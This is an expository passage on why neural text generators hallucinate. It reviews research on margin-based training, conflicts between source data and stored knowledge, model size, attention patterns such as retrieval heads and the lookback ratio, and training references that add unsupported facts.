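p(t) is the translation model's probability for the reference word. The fraction shrinks as the margin grows, so the translation model lowers its penalty by predicting the reference word better than the language model does. The factor 1 − p(t) removes most of the penalty for words the translation model already predicts well.

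This would backfire if the reference contained unsupported words, because the model would learn to write them. The sentence-level objective therefore skips any training pair in which at least 30 or 40 percent of the reference words, depending on the languages, have a negative margin. In one such pair, the Chinese sentence was about twins with very different characters, while the English "translation" was a question about how someone's mother had kept the peace between two men. More than half of the English words had negative margins.

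The table gives BLEU scores for three language pairs. It also gives three annotators' ratings, from 1 to 5, for 100 of the Chinese-English translations. Adequacy is how much of the source's meaning a translation conveys. Each row builds on the one above it.

| Training | English-German | English-French | Chinese-English | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.22 | 41.07 | 25.75 | 4.04 | 4.66 |
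| With a language model trained alongside | 27.97 | 41.14 | 25.90 | 4.12 | 4.86 |
| With the token-level objective | 28.47 | 41.56 | 26.94 | 4.26 | 4.87 |
| With the sentence-level objective | 28.58 | 41.70 | 27.25 | 4.41 | 4.91 |

The full method gained 1.36, 0.63 and 1.50 BLEU points over the baseline. More than half of the English-German gain came from training a language model alongside the translation model, without using the margin. For the other two pairs, nearly all of the BLEU gain came from the new objectives, as did most of the gain in adequacy.

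How much the margin contributed is less clear. The fraction in the penalty falls only from 0.52 to 0.48 as the margin goes from −0.5 to 0.5. For words in that range, including A and B, the penalty is close to (1 − p(t))/2, which doesn't involve the language model. When the researchers removed the factor 1 − p(t), the Chinese-English score dropped from 26.94 to 25.85, slightly below the score from joint training alone. They don't report testing that factor without the margin. They also rated adequacy rather than counting hallucinations, and a translation can lose adequacy by leaving something out.

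### Phrasing habits and stored knowledge

A high source-free probability can come from phrasing habits the model learned from the task data. Many basketball reports mention a winning streak, for instance, so a model trained on them may add one whether or not the table supports it. The high probability can also come from stored knowledge about the world. If a source gives London as the capital of Poland, a model may still write "Warsaw". The margin can't be used to separate these two causes, because it uses only the probability.

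Telling phrasing habits apart from stored knowledge matters for testing and for choosing a remedy. Phrasing habits should be strongest on inputs that resemble the training data, and better training data should weaken them. Stored knowledge should do the most harm when the source contradicts a well-known fact, and none when the source is about invented people and places.

An early experiment shows how easily one can pass for the other. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, fine-tuned T5 to answer questions from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. One altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage,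 and computed a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here p_o is how often the model gave the original answer and p_s how often it gave the substitute. The ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from the training set, 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had occurred in that set, and 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had not. Most of the memorized answers therefore seem to have come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, although the answers missing from the training set may also be less well known. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) used a similar comparison and attributed memorization almost exclusively to fine-tuning.

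Models also ignored the altered passages more often when they had been trained with less relevant passages. In the word-dropout experiments in translation, networks similarly relied less on an input that had been unreliable in training. To correct this, Longpre and colleagues added altered passages with matching answers to the training set, which cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. Accuracy on unaltered questions whose answers had not occurred in training rose from 32.9 to 40.0 percent, though it fell on the training questions.

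### Conflicts with what current models know

In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, the memorization ratio rose with model size. For questions with familiar answers, it went from under 15 percent for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found a similar trend in 31 newer and older models without task-specific fine-tuning. They gave the models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, and the rank correlation between model size and the share of memorized answers was 0.53.

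This trend arises partly because a model can override the source only with facts it learned in training. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained no false statement.

Better-known facts are also harder to override. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examines cases where the stored answer competes openly with the context, for instance because the model has already committed to it. Each additional unit of log-popularity reduced the odds of following the context by 31 to 40 percent. A Llama model followed the context in 84.6 percent of cases for its least firmly stored facts and 53.8 percent for its most firmly stored ones.

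These rates depend heavily on the prompt. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95 percent of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Replacing the one-sentence false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the context more often. Results from one-line prompts are therefore weak evidence of how often a model will override a whole article or table.

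How much a model's stored knowledge interferes also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used the same facts in several tasks. When models only had to copy out the sentence that answered a question, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted their stored knowledge. When they had to explain and choose an answer using only the passage, all of them did worse if it contradicted what they knew. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower on passages with implausible contradictions than on passages that agreed with its knowledge. Describing a table is somewhere between these tasks, since the model can copy the values but has to compose the sentence itself.

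### Describing false and fictional data

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, directly tested how stored knowledge affects data-to-text generation. They took questions and answers about Czech and Slovak topics, written by native speakers from local Wikipedia pages, and converted them into triples, each of which states one fact as a subject, relation and object. They made counterfactual versions by replacing names, dates and other values with real ones of the same type, and fictional versions with invented entities. This produced 2,847 inputs of one to nine triples each.

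Nine open-weight models, from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3.5 122B, described every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Their instructions were to use only the given information and preserve all values exactly. If stored knowledge often overrode the data, the descriptions of counterfactual inputs should have been clearly less faithful.

The researchers had more than 100,000 descriptions to score, so they needed a language model as a judge. They compared several candidates' scores with their own ratings on two sets of descriptions, a tuning set of 540 that they used to refine the judge's instructions and a held-out set of 108. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily. Claude Opus 5 agreed best on both sets, at 0.78 and 0.76, but was too expensive for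 the full data. Kimi K3 scored 0.71 on both, and the researchers chose it for its balance of agreement and cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored 0.56 on the tuning set and only 0.35 on the held-out set, even though the researchers had used DeepSeek to tune the instructions.

Kimi's average faithfulness scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows for the 912 facts with all three versions:

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
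|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Before rounding, the penalty was 0.049 points for counterfactual inputs and 0.030 for fictional ones. The model has no stored facts about an invented person that could contradict the data, so the penalty for fictional inputs must have another cause, such as unfamiliar names or odd combinations. If the same difficulty affects counterfactual inputs, the conflict with stored knowledge accounts for only about 0.02 points.

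Even the remaining penalty may come from the judge. On the descriptions that people had also rated, Kimi's scores exceeded the annotators' by 0.35 points for factual inputs but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. That 0.19-point difference is almost four times the penalty, large enough to account for all of it. One can't simply subtract the difference, though, because the researchers deliberately included many poor descriptions in the rated sample.

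With DeepSeek as the judge, the penalty for counterfactual inputs was 0.177. DeepSeek also reported hallucinations in 10.7 percent of the large models' descriptions of inputs they had classified as counterfactual, against 3.2 percent for those they had classified as factual. Kimi's figures for the same descriptions were 0.7 and 0.6 percent. A study that used only DeepSeek would have concluded that stored knowledge does substantial harm. A judge can be roughly right on average and still make errors that favor one side of a comparison, so DeepSeek's overall accuracy gave little warning of the problem. On the tuning set, 81 percent of its scores were within one point of the annotators' scores.

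The cause of DeepSeek's bias is unclear. When the researchers told it which inputs were counterfactual, its scores for those inputs rose by 0.25 points, but its agreement with the annotators fell. When they asked it to classify the sentences itself, it misclassified 45 percent of the counterfactual ones as factual.

An average penalty of 0.049 points can hide a few serious errors. For example, it would arise if one description in 80 dropped from 5 to 1. Some cases were plain overrides. The counterfactual triple dated the Battle of White Mountain, fought in 1620, to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620. The same model also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he hadn't been born yet.

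The researchers tried a prompt that told models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false. Overall scores fell by only 0.012, and nearly half the descriptions were identical to the earlier ones. Llama 4 Scout, which might have been expected to benefit, lost 0.19 points.

The models may not have known the original facts, in which case swapping them created no conflict. The researchers chose local topics because benchmark data on them was less likely to be in the training text, but this also makes the test easier. When asked to classify the inputs as factual, fictional or counterfactual, the best model was right 54 percent of the time, and the small ones did little better than chance. However, large models scored almost the same on inputs they had classified as counterfactual (4.92) as on those they had classified as factual (4.94), and medium models scored higher on the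 counterfactual ones (4.80 against 4.72). Small models did worse on inputs they had classified as counterfactual, but many of their errors came from using the wrong language or copying the triples unchanged.

The test does not show how models would treat data that contradicts facts as famous as capital cities. The models also wrote little or no reasoning before answering.

### Whether larger models are less faithful to data

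In tests of data-to-text generation by Kochelka and colleagues, larger models were more faithful to their data than smaller ones. If stored knowledge were a major cause of hallucination in this task, we might expect the opposite, because larger models know more. Average scores ranged from 3.49 for the smallest model to 4.96 for gpt-oss-120b. Much of that difference came from Upper Sorbian, in which small models averaged 1.43 and large ones 4.85. In English, the averages were 4.70 and 4.97.

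The title of *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (Mahapatra, Roy and Garain, 2025) suggests that the problem grows rapidly with size. The paper's main results show an exponential decline. It fits this curve to the inconsistency f of a model with x billion parameters:

$$f(x) = C e^{\beta x} + D$$

D is the inconsistency that remains however large the model gets. Where the fit was reliable, β was between −1.8 and −0.6. With β = −1, increasing a model's size to 3 billion parameters removes 95 percent of the inconsistency that greater size can remove. In the experiments, inconsistency fell quickly up to about 3 or 4 billion parameters and then leveled off.

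The exceptions were E2E and ViGGO, a set of video game descriptions, where inconsistency rose with model size under greedy decoding or beam search. Mahapatra and colleagues suggest that larger models overfit these narrow datasets, and that choosing the most probable words then reproduces errors from the training references. Such errors would come from learned phrasing and wouldn't require knowledge about restaurants or games, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

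The claim that larger models may sacrifice faithfulness comes from *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Mahapatra and Garain. Its only faithfulness measure was BARTScore, the average probability a BART model assigns to the output's words given the source. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered Llama 2's score only slightly, from 0.094 to 0.089 on E2E and from 0.106 to 0.105 on WebNLG. For T5, the larger model scored slightly higher on E2E. BARTScore also depends on a language model's probabilities, so unusual but faithful wording can lower it.

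| Study | Models | Inputs | Measure | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahapatra and Garain | 12 fine-tuned, up to 13 billion parameters | Five standard datasets, with beam search | BARTScore | Slightly lower scores in most comparisons |
| Mahapatra and colleagues | 19 fine-tuned, up to 13 billion | The same datasets, with four decoding methods | Four consistency measures, including AlignScore | Less inconsistency up to 3 or 4 billion, except on E2E and ViGGO with greedy decoding or beam search |
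| Kochelka and colleagues | 9 prompted, up to 122 billion | Factual, fictional and counterfactual triples in four languages | Language-model judge, checked against human ratings | Higher scores |

The results of the two studies of fine-tuned models agree more than their conclusions suggest. The 2024 experiments used beam search throughout, and the 2025 experiments also found a decline in faithfulness with beam search on two datasets, E2E and ViGGO. Together, the studies support a limited warning about fine-tuning larger models on narrow data and then always choosing the most probable words. Neither study altered the facts in its inputs, so neither shows that larger models replace input data with stored knowledge.

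The results of Kochelka and colleagues suggest instead that current large models seldom override the source when asked to describe a few obscure facts. This is compatible with memory having a stronger influence in question answering. A question can trigger a stored answer directly, while a request to put triples into words supplies the values, so the model only has to express them.

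## When attention misses the source

A text generator is more likely to follow a phrasing habit instead of its source when it gets weak evidence from the source. It gets that evidence through attention, so some researchers trace hallucinations to attention that goes to the wrong place, such as the prefix, a punctuation mark or the wrong part of a long document.

### How attention works

To predict a word, the network gives every position it can read a score s for its relevance to the current step. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

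$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The result is an average of the vectors at those positions, weighted by α. When a model is about to name the treatment in the patient table, a weight of 0.8 on "antibiotics" means that word's vector makes up most of the average. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel and score the positions differently. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 1,024 heads in total.

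In an encoder-decoder model, cross-attention covers only the source, so its weights on the source sum to 1 however long the prefix is. The source can still lose influence if those weights fall on tokens with little content, or if later computation depends mostly on the decoder's own summary of the prefix.

In a decoder-only model, the source and the prefix share one pool of attention. Suppose the source has 81 tokens. The one needed for the next word has exp(s) = 20, and the other 80 have exp(s) = 1, for a total of 100. If every prefix token has exp(s) = 2, the shares change as the model writes:

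| Prefix length | Share of attention on the source | Share on the needed token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 83% | 17% |
| 50 tokens | 50% | 10% |
| 200 tokens | 20% | 4% |

The network can avoid this dilution by learning to score the needed token higher. Raising the score from about 3 to 7.6 makes exp(s) about 2,000, which gives the token 81 percent of the attention even with 200 prefix tokens.

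### Attention that gets stuck

The first detailed observations came from translation. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues showed that inserting a single token into a source sentence could make a model produce an unrelated translation. The models were recurrent networks, and their attention weights stayed on the same few source tokens throughout the translation. Other researchers saw attention fixed on the full stop or the end-of-sentence marker.

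Models differ in how easily their translations detach from the source. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) inserted an unknown word at different positions in Romanian sentences. Translation quality fell sharply, especially when the word came early. Inserting a common Romanian word did less damage, and the unknown word affected an Estonian-English model much less. Models also produce detached translations of unaltered sentences, which *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) links to noise in the training data.

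Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested the idea of stuck attention on a larger scale. They altered 50,000 English sentences by misspelling words, capitalizing words or inserting a token at the beginning. They counted a Chinese translation of an altered sentence as a hallucination if the model had translated the original reasonably well but the two translations shared almost nothing. This procedure produced 2,200 pairs of a normal translation and a hallucination. In one pair, a few misspellings turned a passage about Republicans abroad into a notice about deleting user comments.

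They measured source contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Voita and colleagues had used, and tested three hypotheses. The first was that the source as a whole contributes less during a hallucination. Instead, it contributed slightly more, by about 0.1. Voita and colleagues had found a drop, but they had made the model continue from an unrelated prefix, whereas here the model wrote its own.

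The second hypothesis was that only a few source tokens contribute, and the third that the same tokens contribute at every step. To test the third, Xu and colleagues measured staticity, the cosine similarity between the contributions at neighboring stages of the translation. If three source words contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at one stage and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 at the next, the similarity is 0.26. If nothing changes, it is 1. The table shows how far hallucinations differed from normal translations, in standard deviations:

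| Pattern | Measured with | Repetitive hallucinations | Fluent hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source tokens that contribute much | Relevance propagation | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| | Attention weights | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Staticity | Relevance propagation | +3.16 | +2.16 |
| | Attention weights | +1.92 | −1.10 |

Relevance propagation supported both hypotheses. Attention weights gave the opposite result for fluent hallucinations, the kind most likely to mislead a reader. The end-of-sentence marker supplied 10.8 percent of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2 percent in normal translations, so it did not have the role that earlier work had suggested.

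The researchers then trained a detector with fewer than 400 parameters on these patterns and tested it on 831 translations of unaltered sentences, which bilingual annotators had labeled. They report the AUC, the percent chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random other translation. Guessing scores 50. The detector scored 96.5 for English-Chinese and 91.4 for German-English. The same features computed from attention weights scored 68.6 and 70.1, and the translation model's probabilities did no better than guessing. Without staticity, the detector's scores fell to 80.0 and 76.6.

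The test set contained far more hallucinations than normal use would produce. Among translations of 10,000 news sentences, 9 of the 20 that the detector rated most suspicious were hallucinations.

### Symptom or cause

A detector can rely on attention patterns that correlate with errors, whether or not they cause the errors. Xu and colleagues altered the source text, not the attention, and a misspelled word could damage the vectors that the encoder produces. Attention might then stay in one place because none of the vectors contain useful information, and moving it would not help. Showing that attention causes the errors requires changing attention while leaving the text alone.

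*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a study of captioning models, whose source is an image, shows how a similar pattern could arise as a symptom. When a model named a real object, its attention was concentrated on the relevant area, but when it invented objects, its attention was diffuse and nearly the same for each. Inventions usually come late in a caption. They came earlier when the researchers cropped the picture or put two sentences of description in the prompt, both of which leave fewer recognizable objects to mention. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model that has run out of such objects keeps writing to make the caption seem complete, which would explain why its attention scatters.

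The experiment in *Shadows in the Attention* doesn't isolate attention either, although Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe their results as causal evidence. They added up to 15 pieces of text to questions about common misconceptions, and both the error rate and the change in attention increased. The added text could have caused both. They also checked answers against accepted truths rather than a source.

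### Copying and coverage

One way to give attention more control is to let the model copy. Abigail See, Peter Liu and Christopher Manning introduced a widely used version, the pointer-generator, in *Get To The Point* (2017). At each step it mixes two distributions, one over the vocabulary and one over the words of the source:

$$P(w) = p_{gen}\,P_{vocab}(w) + (1-p_{gen})\sum_{i:\,x_i=w}\alpha_i$$

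The network computes p_gen, the probability of generating a word instead of copying one. When it copies, the probability of choosing a word w is the total attention on every place where w occurs in the source. Suppose the vocabulary distribution gives "amoxicillin" 0.5 and "antibiotics" 0.2, but attention puts 0.7 on "antibiotics" in the patient table. With p_gen = 0.6, "antibiotics" gets 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40, while "amoxicillin", which isn't in the table, gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so copying reverses their order. *Get To The Point* found copying vital for reproducing rare words accurately.

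The same paper added coverage, a penalty for returning to parts of the source that the model has already read. The coverage c_i of a source position is the total attention it has received at earlier steps. *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018) gives the training loss for a step as

$$L_t = -\log P(w_t^*) + \lambda\sum_i \min(\alpha_i, c_i)$$

where w*_t is the reference word and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a word received 0.7 of the attention earlier and receives 0.7 again, it adds 0.7 to the sum, while a word the model hasn't read yet adds nothing.

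Coverage therefore penalizes the pattern that Xu and colleagues later found in hallucinations, but it was designed to stop summaries from repeating themselves. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that it did that and raised ROUGE scores. Higher ROUGE scores, however, are weak evidence of faithfulness. *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020) recounts that the pointer-generator with coverage was the leading summarization system from 2017 until Transformer models overtook it on ROUGE.

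Copying makes supported words more likely, but the model can still generate unsupported ones. In *Sticking to the Facts*, Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) trained a pointer-generator on WikiBio, which pairs fact boxes from Wikipedia biographies with the first sentence of the article. One box gave Frank Lino's name, date and place of birth, and an "FBI surveillance photo". The model called Lino, a member of the Bonanno crime family, "an American criminal defense attorney".

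### Confident decoding

Tian and colleagues propose that a word which conveys information needs attention to the source, while a word which belongs to the sentence template does not. Their confidence score for a word combines the two conditions:

$$C_t(y_t) = A_t + (1-A_t)\,P_B(y_t \mid \text{prefix})$$

A_t measures how much the current prediction depends on attention to the source, from 0 to 1. It compares the size of the source vector a_t with that of the decoder's own state h_t and their sum v_t:

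$$A_t = \frac{\lVert a_t\rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert a_t\rVert+\lVert h_t\rVert+\lVert v_t\rVert\right)}$$

The researchers also changed the softmax so that the weights can sum to less than 1, which allows the model not to attend at all. In their examples, A_t was 0.6 to 0.9 for words with support in the source, and 0.2 to 0.5 for template words and hallucinations. P_B comes from a language model without the source, and it separates the last two groups. With illustrative values:

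| Word | A | P_B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lino" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| "born" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| "attorney" | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

The method of Miao and colleagues counts a high source-free probability against a word, while that of Tian and colleagues counts it in the word's favor. Tian and colleagues therefore need a language model that learns templates but not which facts tend to go together. They hide much of each source-specific word from the model because it might otherwise learn, for example, to associate the name Walter with pilots.

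During training, the method samples words from each reference, favoring those with high confidence, and trains the generator only on the sample. During generation, it multiplies each word's probability by a power of its confidence. An optional step replaces each word below a confidence threshold with a blank, then deletes the blanks after generation.

Annotators judged 500 descriptions from each system:

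| System | Faithful | Fluent | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 79.6% | 93.6% | 19.1 |
| With confident decoding | 86.8% | 94.6% | 17.0 |
| BERT-to-LSTM | 75.6% | 95.2% | 20.1 |
| With confident decoding, threshold 0.5 | 79.4% | 97.0% | 19.3 |
| With confident decoding, threshold 0.8 | 84.8% | 89.6% | 18.7 |

The most faithful system also wrote the shortest descriptions, so some of its gain comes from writing less. Its description of Lino, for example, stopped at "is an American." These figures also overstate faithfulness to the table, because annotators accepted a statement if either the table or the reference supported it.

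Attention accounts for only part of the improvement. The full method raised the pointer-generator's PARENT precision from 77.59 to 79.52. When the researchers replaced the confidence score with the model's ordinary probability for the word, precision was 78.77, which kept about 60 percent of the gain. Training on whole references instead of sampled words lowered precision further, to 78.25. Much of the benefit may therefore come from skipping reference words that the table doesn't support.

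In another test, Tian and colleagues set the source vectors to zero at random steps. This changed more predictions in the confident BERT-to-LSTM model than in the ordinary version, which is evidence that the confident model relied more on the source. The test doesn't show that this extra reliance made the descriptions more faithful, and most of the changes were hard for a reader to notice.

### The lookback ratio

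In a decoder-only model, it is possible to compare attention to the source with attention to the model's own text directly. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compute a ratio for each head at each step:

$$LR = \frac{\bar A(\text{source})}{\bar A(\text{source})+\bar A(\text{new text})}$$

Ā is the average attention per token, not the total. In the earlier example, the source tokens average 1.23 units and the prefix tokens 2, so the ratio is 0.38 for all three prefix lengths, even though the source's total share drops from 83 to 20 percent. The ratio shows which text a head attends to more per token, and dilution does not affect it.

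The researchers collected summaries and answers from Llama 2 7B, had GPT-4o mark the hallucinated passages, and trained a linear classifier on the ratios of all 1,024 heads. When trained on question answering and tested on summaries, it reached an AUC of 85.3, compared with 83.6 for a classifier that used the model's internal vectors at one layer. The attention classifier's AUC dropped to 66.1 when it was applied to eight-token chunks without information about where a hallucination began or ended. Attention monitors still draw on this work. *LEMON* (2026), for instance, describes the same features.

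Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to guide generation. Llama sampled eight continuations of eight tokens each, the classifier picked the most promising, and the process repeated. The share of XSum summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0 to 58.6 percent. When the internal-vector classifier guided generation instead, the share was 48.9 percent, so sampling several candidates was not enough by itself. The method chooses among texts without changing the model's attention.

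The classifier's coefficients also count against a simple version of the attention hypothesis. Faithful text went with more attention to the source in some heads, but with more attention to what the model had already written in others, perhaps because those heads keep the text consistent. The 100 most informative heads of both kinds together gave an AUC of 82.8, compared with 75.4 for the first kind alone and 74.4 for the second. Increasing attention to the source in every head could therefore do harm.

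### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, did intervene on attention. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle could answer. A head copies a token if its highest attention weight is on a token of the needle and the model then writes that same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies:

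$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle, and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copied. In every model tested, about 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero.

Wu and colleagues then switched off the highest-scoring heads. With about 50 of them off, roughly 5 percent of all heads, every model scored below 50 on the needle test, while switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. The errors changed as more heads were switched off. In one test, the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some of the highest-scoring heads off, a model mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With all of them off, it fluently recommended something else. Switching off these heads lowered Mistral 7B's scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1 percent, but hardly affected its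 scores on questions it could answer from memory.

This is strong evidence that models need these heads to read a source, but weaker evidence that ordinary hallucinations occur because the heads fail, since that claim rests only on observations. When an intact model hallucinated, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, where heads often put unneeded weight. In other errors, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage.

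The score also counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase, which matters for abstractive summaries.

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used the intervention to create training data. They generated answers with the retrieval heads on and off, and trained the model to prefer those generated with the heads on. On HELMET, a set of long-input tasks, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46.40 to 48.68 with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Masking random heads instead gave 47.04. The advantage over random heads was clear for writing with citations, where the score rose from 3.09 to 5.25, against 3.88 with random heads. For summarization, random heads worked slightly better (34.10 against 33.45, from a baseline of 27.81), so that gain had little to do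 with retrieval heads in particular.

### Position in long inputs

Attention also depends on where information appears in the input. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) named this problem. In its experiments, summarized in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the document containing an answer to different positions among irrelevant documents. Models answered best when it was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle.

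The pattern has since become less regular. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Most models did best with facts near the end. In long inputs, they often found a fact in the middle more reliably than one at the start.

*Found in the Middle* (2024) links the effect to attention. When the right document was tenth in the list, the model Vicuna tended to base its wrong answers on the first document. Correcting the attention weights for the bias toward certain positions let the model use documents in the middle, so attention was at least part of the cause in this case.

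### Restating a fact near the question

A model can also fail after it has taken in the right information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts that assign a value to a name, such as KEY1 = apple. After some filler, the prompt sets KEY2 = banana, and after more filler it asks for KEY1. The filler repeats "banana" several times as a distraction. The model has to choose among about 50 words.

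With 1,024 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B gave no correct answers in 400 attempts. With the correct assignments restated every 128 tokens, it answered 399 of 400 correctly. Other models did better at that distance without the restatements, with Gemma 2 2B scoring 99.8 percent and Llama 3.2 3B scoring 45.5 percent.

Using 256 tokens of filler, Karim and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to read the answer from Qwen's final layer. When the model had picked a wrong word from the list, the classifier found the right one 74 percent of the time, against 2 percent by chance. The information had reached the last layer, but the model didn't use it. At 512 tokens the figure fell to 39 percent, so some of the information also seems to be lost with more distance.

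Restating the fact changes the text by repeating the answer and putting it closer to the question, so it doesn't show that attention was at fault. The researchers designed two controls, one that restates something irrelevant and one that restates the wrong value, but reported no results for either.

More direct evidence comes from activation patching, which copies the output of one component from a successful run into a failing one. Copying the output of a single late attention layer recovered up to 36 percent of the lost preference for the correct word in Gemma, 23 percent in Llama and 18 percent in Qwen. Copying the output of some late feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, made the failing run worse. Karim and colleagues conclude that these layers corrupt the correct answer, but the result shows only that their output from a successful run doesn't help in a failing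 one.

Restating the fact didn't always work. In a harder version of the task, the prompt gave one name three values in turn and asked for the first. With 2,048 tokens of filler, restating the fact raised Llama's accuracy only from 0 to 0.3 percent, because the model often no longer answered with a word from the list.

Karim and colleagues limit their main claims to synthetic tasks and leave open whether the same mechanism explains errors in answering questions about real documents. They also tested larger models on a more natural task, looking up facts in notes. At the longest distance, restating the facts raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43 to 60 percent and Gemma 2 9B's from 82 to 100 percent.

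## When the training references themselves add facts

Over-reliance on the prefix, phrasing habits and misplaced attention can all make a model depart from its source. A model may also depart from its source because it has correctly learned to imitate its training examples. Many references contain facts that the source lacks, a problem researchers call reference divergence, and a model that fits such references perfectly will add unsupported facts too.

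### What maximum likelihood does with an added fact

Suppose that for 30 percent of the tables like the patient table, the writer of the reference adds how long the treatment lasted, such as "for seven days". The tables give no duration, and nothing in them predicts which writers will add one. If q is the model's probability of adding a duration, its average loss at this point is

$$L(q) = -0.3\log q - 0.7\log(1-q)$$

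The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model adds a duration with probability q = 0.3. It rises to 2.07 at q = 0.001 and is infinite at q = 0. Maximum likelihood training therefore penalizes the more faithful model. Minimum risk training doesn't avoid the problem, because it scores outputs against the same references.

With sampling, the best-fitting model adds a duration to 30 percent of its descriptions. With three such details, each added independently at that rate, 66 percent of descriptions would contain at least one. Greedy decoding leaves the duration out if the other 70 percent of references all continue the same way. But if they split evenly among three wordings, each wording has a probability of only 23 percent, and greedy decoding picks the duration, which has 30 percent.

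The model's additions are also less accurate than the writers'. A writer may know a treatment's duration from elsewhere, while the model can only draw on how common each duration is. If half of all treatments last seven days, 30 percent last five and 20 percent last ten, a duration sampled at those rates is right 38 percent of the time. A model's additions can therefore be mostly false even when every addition in its training references is true.

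### How common such references are

In XSum, the reference is the sentence with which a BBC journalist introduced the article, and it often contains information that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked three annotators to mark unsupported words in the references for 500 articles and in four systems' summaries of them. The table gives the share of summaries in which all three marked the same word:

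| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer pretrained as BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

The systems added outside information almost as often as the journalists did, as the noise explanation predicts. Over 90 percent of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false. Maynez and colleagues presumed, without checking, that the journalists' additions were true.

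Intrinsic hallucinations don't fit the explanation as well. The systems misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the references did, so they can't have learned all of these errors from the references.

XSum is still one of the most common datasets for evaluating summaries, according to *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025). Gigaword, a dataset of news articles, is also noisy. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) classified 300 of its headlines and found that 35 percent needed facts missing from the text.

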